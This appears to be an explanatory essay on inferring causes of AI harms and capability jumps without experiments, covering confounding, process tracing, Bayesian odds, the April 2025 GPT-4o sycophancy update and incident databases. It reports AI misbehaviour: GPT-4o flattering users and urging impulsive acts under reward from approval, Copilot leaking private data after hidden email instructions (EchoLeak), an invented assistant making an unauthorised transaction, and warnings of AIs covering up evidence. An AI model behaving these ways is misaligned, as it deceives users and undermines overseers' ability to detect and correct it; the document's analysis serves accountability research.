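# How the causes of AI harms and capability jumps are inferred without experiments

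## What it means to ask for a cause when there was no experiment

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with whether one thing caused another, and how large the effect was. Its most trusted tool is the experiment, in which a researcher decides who receives a treatment and who doesn't, then compares the two groups. Many questions about artificial intelligence come up too late for an experiment. When a person has come to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, or a new model has scored far above its predecessors, people who ask why have only the record of what happened to work from.

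A *deployed-AI harm* is an injury or loss that follows someone's use of a released AI system. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's negligence caused the death of a 15-year-old. Such suits can end without anyone deciding what caused the harm. The chatbot company Character.AI and its partner Google settled two earlier ones without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (2026). A *capability jump* is a rise in measured AI performance larger than the earlier trend predicts. The apparent speed-up of AI progress in 2024 may be one. For both harms and jumps, the evidence is usually an *observational history*, a record in which nobody assigned the supposed cause, such as the saved chats of a person who later came to harm.

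### Two possible outcomes and one history

Suppose a person may or may not use a chatbot over the coming year, and let Y be 1 if she has a mental-health crisis and 0 if she doesn't. Her *potential outcomes* are Y(1), the outcome she would have as a user, and Y(0), the outcome she would have as a non-user. The effect of the chatbot on her is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if she would have a crisis only as a user, −1 if she would have one only as a non-user, and 0 if the chatbot makes no difference. In *Causality and Statistical Learning*, Gelman (2010) credits the notation to the statisticians Neyman and Rubin.

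Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If she uses the chatbot, the record contains Y(1), while Y(0) is a *counterfactual*, what would have happened if she hadn't used it and everything before that point had been the same. Better logs can't supply Y(0), because it never happened. Observing her after she stops using the chatbot helps only a little, because by then she has changed and has already had conversations with it. A capability jump is harder to explain in one respect, because researchers can compare many chatbot users with one another but have only one 2024 to study.

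Random assignment lets us estimate the average effect of the chatbot, though not its effect on any one person. If a coin toss determines who uses the chatbot, users and non-users will be alike on average in everything that came before the toss, including things nobody measured. The non-users' crisis rate then estimates the rate the users would have had without the chatbot, and the difference between the two groups' rates estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

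Researchers have run such trials on milder outcomes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked daily to a companion chatbot with people who played word games. After three weeks the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group had reported a stronger desire for social contact on days 7 and 14.

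However, a randomised trial shows the effects only of what it randomised. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomised the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute daily minimum, and their average use ranged from about 1 minute a day to about 28. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. The paper's heading for this result uses the word "impacts", which is stronger than the design allows, since lonelier people may talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers concede that the overall fall in loneliness over the four weeks could reflect holidays or the season.

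### How a harmless chatbot can look dangerous

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk of a crisis. In this invented example, distressed people have a 1% risk of a crisis in a year and everyone else has a 0.1% risk. Distressed people are also more likely to use the chatbot, so 4,000 of 10,000 users are distressed, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 non-users. On average, 46 users and 19 non-users would have a crisis that year, even though the chatbot caused none of them.

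| Group | Distressed | Their crises | Not distressed | Their crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users | 4,000 | 40 | 6,000 | 6 | 46 |
| 10,000 non-users | 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 9 | 19 |

Users have nearly two and a half times as many crises as non-users. Distress here is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. With X = 1 for users, X = 0 for non-users and E for an average, the observed gap splits into two parts:

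E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1] + (E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0])

The first term on the right is the effect of the chatbot on its users. The bracket is the difference in risk that would have existed between the two groups anyway. In the example the observed gap is 0.46% − 0.19% = 0.27 percentage points, the effect is zero, and the bracket accounts for all of it. Had a coin assigned the 20,000 people, each group would have had about 2,500 distressed members and 32 or 33 crises. (A trial of 981 people drawn from this population would expect about three crises in a year, too few to learn much from, which is one reason why trials of chatbots measure loneliness instead.)

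Without a coin, the remedy is to compare like with like. Among the distressed, users and non-users both have a 1% risk; among the rest, both have 0.1%; and the apparent danger vanishes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, state what this takes, using a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. An analyst must know, or be able to assume, how the doctor chose, and must have data on the patient characteristics that the doctor used. If either is missing, the comparison fails unless some further assumption rescues it. (Difference-in-differences, for one, compares changes over time instead of levels.)

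If someone measured distress only after people started using the chatbot, and the chatbot caused some of that distress, comparing equally distressed people would hide part of the harm. Gelman mentions that even R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, once adjusted for an intermediate outcome in this way.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The link remained after they adjusted for age, gender, education, income and social media use. But each person answered only once, and they write that their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more. They also could not rule out unmeasured confounders such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

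In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) modeled the same sort of association in reverse, with AI use as the outcome. Among 1,805 adults under 50, those with marked depressive or anxiety symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of turning to AI for mental-health support, and those with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of doing so heavily. Distress would produce this pattern if it were a confounder, but a one-off survey can't establish whether the distress or the AI use came first.

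The exposure may also be defined too broadly. *Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, found no association after adjustment between how often students used AI overall and their depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had fewer symptoms, while those who used it for chat or companionship had more. "AI use" probably lumps together activities that have different effects and attract different people.

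*Selection bias*, a related error, arises when the cases observed, or the causes they received, depend on the outcome. Of the 65 crises in the invented population, 46 happened to users. A law firm that takes on only people who had a crisis after using the chatbot will have 46 files, and chatbot use will precede the crisis in every one, whether the chatbot is harmful or has no effect. A similar error can occur with capability jumps, because people ask why scores rose sharply in a particular year but seldom ask about the flat years, and part of any unusually large rise may be noise.

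### Forward and reverse questions

So far we have started from a possible cause, the chatbot, and asked what it does. People more often start from an outcome and ask what caused it. *Why ask why?* (Gelman and Imbens, 2013) calls the first kind of question a *forward* causal question and the second a *reverse causal question*. It argues that statistics can estimate answers only to forward questions. Reverse questions help by pointing to something that the current model of the world fails to explain, which suggests which forward questions to ask next.

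Gelman and Imbens open with the example of a map that shows an unexpected number of cancers in one small place. Asking why there are so many presupposes a model, perhaps an unspoken one, in which location should make no difference once an analyst has allowed for known characteristics such as age. The data don't fit that model, and Gelman and Imbens describe two ways to repair it. The model may lack a cause, such as a carcinogen that is more common in that area, or it may lack an attribute of the people, such as a genetic background that makes them more susceptible. Adding either one could make the link between place and cancer disappear, but only the first is something a health department could remove. The cluster may also need no explanation beyond chance, since a few areas will have high counts by chance if the map has enough small areas.

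Anyone who sees a sudden rise in AI test scores faces the same choices. A new training method might be the missing cause. A change in the set of models tested would be closer to a missing attribute. Chance is also possible, because with enough benchmarks, at least one will jump. The investigator can then turn each suspicion into a forward question, such as how much lower the scores would have been without the new method.

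Gelman and Imbens also claim that a reverse question "does not in general have a well-defined answer", even with all possible data. They give the example that taller people earn more. One researcher may explain this by childhood nutrition, which affects both height and productivity, and another by adult health. Both can be right, and which answer is more useful depends on the purpose. In an earlier essay, Gelman asks whether North Vietnam won its war because of the Tet Offensive, American public opinion, General Giap's skill or the terrain. He thinks that merely asking this question shows that it can't be answered, although he allows that some other "why" questions, such as why one group of pupils does better than another, are difficult without being meaningless.

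Gelman and Imbens count a historical counterfactual as a forward question, even though it concerns the past, because it is about the effect of a specific cause. For example, "Why did this teenager die?" is a reverse question, but "Would he have lived if the chatbot had ended the conversation?" is a forward one.

In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) interpret Gelman and Imbens's reverse question as still a search for which factors affect an outcome in general. They distinguish this from the question courts face, which is whether a particular exposure caused a particular outcome when both have occurred. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but the distinction is also substantive, because a perfect answer to the general question can leave the particular one unanswered.

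### One event and a class of events

A lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor raised the two questions separately. Dawid and Musio recount that more than three thousand women sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, claiming that the drug had given them diabetes. They had to establish *general causation* (can Lipitor cause diabetes?) and then *specific causation* (did it cause diabetes in these women?). The court found no general causation at the lower doses, left the question open for the 80 mg dose, and held that the two women whose cases it examined closely had not established specific causation. The uncertainty was whether the drug had caused a given plaintiff's diabetes, since nobody disputed that she had taken it and fallen ill.

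Dawid and colleagues show why even an ideal trial can leave it uncertain whether a treatment helped a particular person. Suppose a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds, and Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine cures a third of children and does nothing to the rest, then half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, and the chance that it helped Ann is 1 in 2. If it cures two thirds and makes the remaining third ill, then it certainly helped her. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which chance applies to Ann.

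Knowing every step between an exposure and an outcome does not generally show whether the exposure caused the outcome either. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, describe a chain in which an exposure, an intermediate event and an outcome all occurred, and the analyst knows how likely each step was with and without the one before it. In this example, the probability that removing the exposure would have prevented the outcome can still be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

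A single event can also have more than one full cause. Under the "but for" test that lawyers use, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Zhou and Sun mention an industrial reactor that shuts down after both a cooling fault and an abnormal feed. If it took both to shut down the reactor, each passes the test, because fixing either one would have prevented the shutdown. If either would have been enough by itself, neither passes, even though the two together stopped the reactor.

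Looking for a single cause is therefore often a mistake. In a 2026 trial over social media, Meta pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life. But according to AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so both accounts could be true. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier measures of attribution leave out how causes interact to produce the outcome.

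If a hundred shutdowns each needed the same two faults, removing either fault would have prevented all hundred, so the two "shares" add up to 200%. Making them add up to 100% requires a rule for splitting the part that the faults caused jointly. One such rule is Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's added contribution over all the orders in which the factors could come in. The answer depends on the method as well as the record. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one event against the traces each should have left, and it produces a chain of events. Variance decomposition produces a share of variation, and regression on observational data produces an average effect.

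## Tracing one harm through its chain of events

Political scientists use process tracing to explain things that happened only once, such as the Soviet Union's decision not to intervene in Eastern Europe in 1989. They test rival explanations against the traces each should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell the explanations apart.

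Process tracing suits reverse causal questions because it starts from an outcome. It needs only one case, so it also suits lawsuits and accident inquiries, but it can't show how often similar events happen.

### How to test an explanation against the record

An investigation usually begins with a timeline. Collier points out that analysing how a situation unfolded requires first describing it accurately at several moments. For someone who came to harm after talking to a chatbot, the timeline would include what she wrote, what the chatbot answered, which version of the model was running on each day, and what else was happening in her life.

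The investigator then lists rival explanations, including ordinary ones such as an illness that began before she opened an account. For each explanation, the investigator asks what the record should contain if it is true, and whether the record would contain the same thing if it were false. For instance, if the chatbot started her delusion, the messages she sent to friends before her first conversation with the chatbot should show no sign of it. The investigator writes down these predictions before checking the record, then becomes more or less confident in each explanation based on what the record contains.

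Some findings matter much more than others. Collier sorts them into four tests and illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

A *straw-in-the-wind test* looks for a trace that is somewhat more likely if the explanation is true. The stable dog did nothing on the night the horse vanished, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse, perhaps Straker himself, but this is only weak evidence against him.

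A *hoop test* looks for something that must be present if an explanation is true. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing only keeps it possible. If the suspect Fitzroy Simpson killed Straker, for example, he must have had a weapon. He did carry one, but that doesn't prove his guilt, because an innocent man might carry one too.

A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that hardly anything but the suspected cause could have produced. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that evening, so the plot began in the household. If Holmes had found no such clue, the household would have remained under suspicion, because plotters don't always leave one.

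A *doubly decisive test* confirms one explanation and rules out all the others. A single finding rarely does this, and investigators usually get the same effect by combining weaker ones. In the story, the curry rules out Simpson and the force of the blow rules out suicide. The remaining suspect is the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete, and many readers of the story would have left out the horse. The tests also depend on background knowledge. Straker was carrying an odd surgical knife, which an investigator will treat as a smoking gun for his plan to harm the horse if they think such a knife is extraordinary, but as a straw in the wind if they think it is only a little unusual.

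Rival explanations can also both be true, as the home life and the negligence could be in the social media trial. Evidence for one is then not evidence against the other. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with bringing such rivals into process tracing.

### Turning the tests into odds

The four tests are rough versions of a rule from probability theory. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes them as drawing informally on Bayesian logic, the logic of revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. To compare explanation H1 with explanation H2 after finding evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form is

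odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

where P(E | H1) is the probability of finding E if H1 is true. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the evidence looks. If the investigator searches and finds nothing, the ratio becomes (1 − P(E | H1)) / (1 − P(E | H2)).

With invented probabilities, the four tests look like this:

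| Test | Chance of the trace if H1 is true | Chance of the trace if H2 is true | Multiply the odds by this if the trace is found | Multiply by this if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking-gun | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

Real evidence can fall anywhere between these rows. Collier warned against taking his categories rigidly, and in an addendum he recommended later work by Humphreys and Jacobs that replaces them with a continuous scale.

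Suppose an online pharmacy's AI assistant tells customers to take twice the correct dose of a medicine, and one of them ends up in hospital. The pharmacy installed a new version of the model on Monday. It has also found an error in the dosage database the assistant uses, but doesn't know when the error was introduced. Assume for now that either the new version or the database error is to blame, but not both, and that the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1.

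If the new model caused the bad advice, the investigator puts the chance that it would begin soon after Monday at 80%. If the database caused it, the advice could have begun on many other days, so she puts that chance at 20%. According to the logs, the advice did begin soon after Monday, so the first likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4 in favor of the new model.

A faulty model would probably also make mistakes about medicines whose database entries are correct. She puts the chance of that at 95% if the model is to blame and 10% if the database is. The logs contain such mistakes, so the second ratio is 95/10 = 9.5, and

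1 × 4 × 9.5 = 38

The odds are now 38 to 1 that the new model was responsible, a probability of about 97%.

She can multiply the two ratios only if the findings are independent under each explanation. Suppose she learns that both come from the same log, which sometimes attaches the wrong dates and medicine names to conversations. If the database was at fault but the log still showed the bad advice starting after Monday, the log's dates may well be wrong, and a log with wrong dates is more likely to attach the mistakes to the wrong medicines too. If this raises the probability of the second finding under the database explanation from 10% to 50%, the second ratio falls to 95/50 = 1.9 and the odds fall to 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. If the second finding only repeats the first, as when two newspapers quote the same customer, its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

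Leaving out an explanation causes a larger error. Suppose the pharmacy also rewrote the assistant's instructions on Monday. If that explanation was initially as likely as each of the other two and predicts both findings as well as the new model does, the odds become 38 to 38 to 1. The probability that the new model was the cause drops from 97% to 49%, and she could not have told from the original calculation that an explanation was missing.

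The ratios are also judgements, because nobody has measured how often the trouble starts on a Monday at pharmacies with faulty databases. An investigator who put the second ratio at 2 would have ended at 8 to 1. Writing the numbers down helps two investigators see where they disagree, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later published more about the causes than AI developers usually do, which makes the episode a good test of how much process tracing can establish.

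OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

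OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In the earlier and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The longer explanation, of 2 May, involved several causes and requires some background on how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with a set of *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight each one has.

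The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

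Two pieces of evidence suggest that the model itself had become more flattering, and that people had not simply started to notice and share its flattery. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also reports that the old version, restored in the rollback, gave more balanced answers, which greater public attention alone would not explain. The company published no measurements of sycophancy from before, during and after the update, so readers have to take its word for the size of the change.

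The rollback is still the best evidence in the case. It comes close to showing what would have happened without the update, since much the same people used the same product with and without it, within days of each other. An unrelated cause would have had to start and stop on nearly the same days as the update, so the bundle of changes almost certainly mattered.

But the rollback can't show which part of the bundle mattered. Suppose the update had contained only three changes, to feedback (the thumbs signal), memory and data. OpenAI could then have built eight models (2 × 2 × 2), one for each combination of changes. The rollback compares only two of them, the model with all three changes and the model with none. The first would be sycophantic and the second would not, whether the thumbs signal was enough by itself or sycophancy needed the memory change too. The likelihood ratio between these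 two explanations is therefore 1, meaning the rollback doesn't favor either.

OpenAI's statement that each change had looked good individually is much weaker evidence for a combination of causes than it first appears. The single-cause explanation appears to fail a hoop test, because if the thumbs signal was enough by itself, a model with only that change should have been sycophantic in testing. But OpenAI also says that it had no evaluations before deployment that specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have made the model sycophantic and still looked beneficial. The combination may still be the right explanation.

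If memory was the main cause, people who had switched it off should have seen little of the problem. OpenAI reports that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. This is mild evidence against memory as the main cause.

OpenAI applied the system-prompt patch some hours before the rollback began, so nobody can credit the rollback with any improvement users saw on Sunday night or early Monday. Even if the patch worked well, that would not show that the old system prompt caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

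A case with only one change is easier to trace. In May 2025 the Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change to its system prompt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions both this case and the GPT-4o problem, and notes that the cause of the GPT-4o problem was not obvious even to OpenAI.

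OpenAI had run an experiment before the launch. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else. OpenAI's test used a small number of people and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new model, and they may well have. Randomisation gives trustworthy results about the outcome being measured, but here that outcome was approval, which flattery tends to raise. OpenAI had also used thumbs clicks in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. OpenAI released the update because of these results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

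All of this concerns why the model's behaviour changed. If a particular person was harmed that weekend, an investigator would also have to establish that she was using the new version, what it told her and what she then did. The investigator would still have to estimate how likely she was to have escaped harm with the old version.

### What evidence survives, and who can reach it

An investigator can only check records that someone has kept. Ezell and colleagues studied which records would help to identify the cause of an incident involving an *AI agent*, a system that can act through tools such as a web browser as well as answer questions. They group the possible causes into system factors (such as training data or a system prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page that the agent read) and what they call cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request).

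*Activity logs* record every input and output of each part of the system, including the user's prompts, the outside material the agent read, any written reasoning, and its actions. *System documentation* covers the exact version of the model, its settings and a log of the developer's changes between versions. *Tool information* covers the agent's tools, their permissions and the errors they returned. The change log would have been the useful record for an outsider investigating GPT-4o, and OpenAI concedes that it disclosed too little about its changes in the release notes.

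Their example of an incident without such records is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private information. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request, or it may have recognized the difference and complied anyway. Either would produce the same leak, and the public advisories describe the leak but omit the logs and reasoning traces that might help determine which happened.

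Ezell and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence that the model cheated, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that it did not.

Records also disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. This especially affects the hoop test, because a missing trace rules out an explanation only if the trace would still be there had the explanation been true. If the developer has already deleted the logs, an investigator learns nothing from their absence. AI agents may also begin to remove traces themselves. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, warned of AIs starting to cover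 up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

Two investigators of the same incident can also reach different conclusions because they have access to different records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the store the assistant searches, a malicious prompt, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

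The company that built the model has *white-box access*, which covers the model's internal parameters, its training data and how it was made. The company uses a technique that estimates which training examples contributed to a behaviour, and reports with high confidence that the steering came from poisoned examples. The financial firm has *grey-box access*, which covers logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use. It finds that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings weaken two of the rival explanations, but the firm still has only medium confidence about the cause.

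A regulator with *black-box access* sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. It can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but this does little to show which explanation on the list is right, because all of them predict harmful advice. The developer has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the regulator's conclusion low confidence.

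They chose these confidence levels themselves, for an incident they made up, and they say their workflow still needs testing on real investigations. They also warn that even white-box techniques indicate a cause but don't prove it, because with large models the methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Still, the GPT-4o episode supports their worry about updates. OpenAI's rollback gave the best evidence about the cause, but it also replaced the faulty model with the old one, so an outsider who started probing ChatGPT in May 2025 would have been examining the wrong model.

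The developer therefore tends to hold the evidence that best explains an incident, and may not want to share it. In *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published in July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. Companies would investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

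Such an investigation would examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs that rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR says outsiders would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR would also like ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model changes. An ablation would supply some of the six models missing from the GPT-4o example. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

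After the Hugging Face security incident of July 2026, outside researchers used transcripts to infer what OpenAI's agents had been trying to achieve. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* did not cover how training had produced that behaviour.

Common Dreams reported that two experts had called for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, so that investigators would no longer depend on a company's consent. Transport investigations suggest what such a body could achieve. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports. A 2022 study used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Most AI incidents have no such reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,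 Benn and Zilka, 2025).

### Hindsight, good stories and interested authors

Warnings look obvious once people know how an event ended. OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", its testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". But the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it didn't say whether testers felt that something was slightly off before every update or only before the April one. Their unease would be strong evidence of a problem if they felt it only in April, but almost no evidence if they felt it every time. Investigators can correct for hindsight by checking whether the same warning signs preceded launches that went well, but this step is easy to skip because nobody is asking about those launches.

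A related worry is that investigators using process tracing may favor an explanation because it makes a good story. It is plausible that thumbs-up clicks made a chatbot sycophantic, since people like being agreed with. The longer explanation, that several changes combined to cause this, is also plausible. The two overlap, but they differ on whether removing the thumbs signal alone would have prevented the problem. An explanation's plausibility belongs in the prior odds, and an investigator who also treats it as evidence counts it twice.

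A prediction that nobody used in building the story helps to test it. Collier describes the *auxiliary outcome*, a side effect that an explanation implies but that lies outside the main chain of events. In "Silver Blaze", some sheep near the stable have gone lame, and Holmes infers that Straker had been practising on them. If the thumbs signal was the main cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, the change should have been larger in conversations where users reward agreement, such as those about personal decisions, than in ones where they can easily check the answer, such as arithmetic. OpenAI could look for that pattern in its logs. The pattern would not prove the story, which currently makes few predictions that could turn out false, but its absence would count against it.

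Investigators often think of an explanation only after seeing some of the evidence. Collier cites work by Fairfield and Charman that uses Bayesian reasoning to defend going back and forth between evidence and ideas, which some critics would call cheating. The defence makes sense because a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis, but it also requires honest priors. An explanation built to fit the evidence will fit it very well, but if it needed many special assumptions to do so, its prior odds should have been low.

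The most serious objection to relying on a company's postmortem is that the company wrote it. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" among the typical kinds of evidence in process tracing, along with smoking guns and comprehensive story lines. A confession is stronger evidence the less likely its author would be to make it if it weren't true. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts and had not been checking for sycophancy before release. Both admissions are embarrassing and could help people suing the company, so it would be odd for OpenAI to invent them. Its claim that several individually sensible changes combined badly is less embarrassing, because it implies that no single decision was obviously wrong. That claim may still be true, but OpenAI's word is weaker evidence for it, so a reader has more reason to want the test results.

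Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best available methods of causal analysis. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the opposite interest and select evidence from the same logs that helps their case. Courts let each side see and challenge the other's evidence, and METR's proposal for independent review would do something similar without a lawsuit.

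### Why incident databases can't give rates

Tracing one harm takes weeks and produces one answer. Public databases of AI incidents cover many more cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and, after merging duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A reader might hope to learn from these records how often AI systems cause harm, or which system is the most dangerous.

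The number of incidents in a database is roughly

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

An incident database contains only reported harms, not the number of people who use each system or the share of harms that go unreported. Suppose chatbot A has 10 million users and harms 1 in 100,000 of them, while chatbot B has 1 million users and harms 1 in 10,000. Each harms 100 people. Chatbot A is famous, so journalists report half of its cases, compared with 5% of chatbot B's. The database then contains 50 incidents for A and 5 for B, which makes A look ten times as dangerous, even though B is ten times as dangerous per user. Changes over time are just as ambiguous, because a rising count could reflect more harm per use, more use or more press interest.

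The share of harms that gets recorded is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections, takes its cases mainly from news reports that members of the public submit. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 of its incidents and describe its statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias". Its founders modelled it on aviation safety databases, but aviation has specialist teams that investigate each accident, and AI has no equivalent. In 2023, the database's editors began collecting official responses from the developers and organisations involved to try to fill this gap, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received one.

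Companies have no general duty to tell the public about AI incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to inform the public. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. They also compared incidents with the risks that companies must disclose to American investors in securities filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. These filings differ from an incident database, but they show how strongly disclosure can depend on the kind of harm. If the recorded share varies that much, no single correction factor can convert a count of incidents into a rate.

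The counts also depend on how an incident is defined, which differs across the three databases. Allmendinger and colleagues chose to count an ongoing episode, along with any lawsuits and investigations that follow, as one incident. Counting each lawsuit separately would give a higher total for the same events.

The databases also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one accident, and the vehicle misidentified a stop sign in the other. Under a broad classification, both would count as collisions with the same kind of injury and the same technical cause, even though the fix for one might not prevent the other.

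The databases are more useful earlier, when an investigator is listing rival explanations. An old case may suggest a cause that nobody had thought of, which matters because leaving out an explanation can badly distort the odds. Blatter uses "possibilistic generalization" for the kind of conclusion that carries over from a traced case to others. If investigators establish that a reward signal made one chatbot sycophantic, developers know that this can happen and can test for it. To learn how often it happens, researchers would need to count the training runs and conversations in which nothing went wrong, which people don't submit to incident databases.

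## The probability that a system caused one person's harm

Incident databases can't show how often people have a mental-health crisis with and without a particular chatbot. Even if researchers knew these rates, a court hearing one user's case would still need to know whether the chatbot caused *her* crisis. The *probability of necessity* connects the rates to an individual case. It is the probability that a harm that followed an exposure would not have happened without the exposure.

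In the notation of potential outcomes, the definition is

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

This probability is the share of chatbot users with a crisis who would have avoided the crisis if they had never used the chatbot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how precisely different kinds of data can determine it.

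### From two risks to one probability

In an invented population, 300 of 100,000 chatbot users have a crisis within a year, a risk of 0.3%. Of 100,000 non-users, 200 do, a risk of 0.2%. The chatbot caused some of the 300 crises among users, and the rest would have happened anyway. An analyst needs two assumptions to work out how many it caused.

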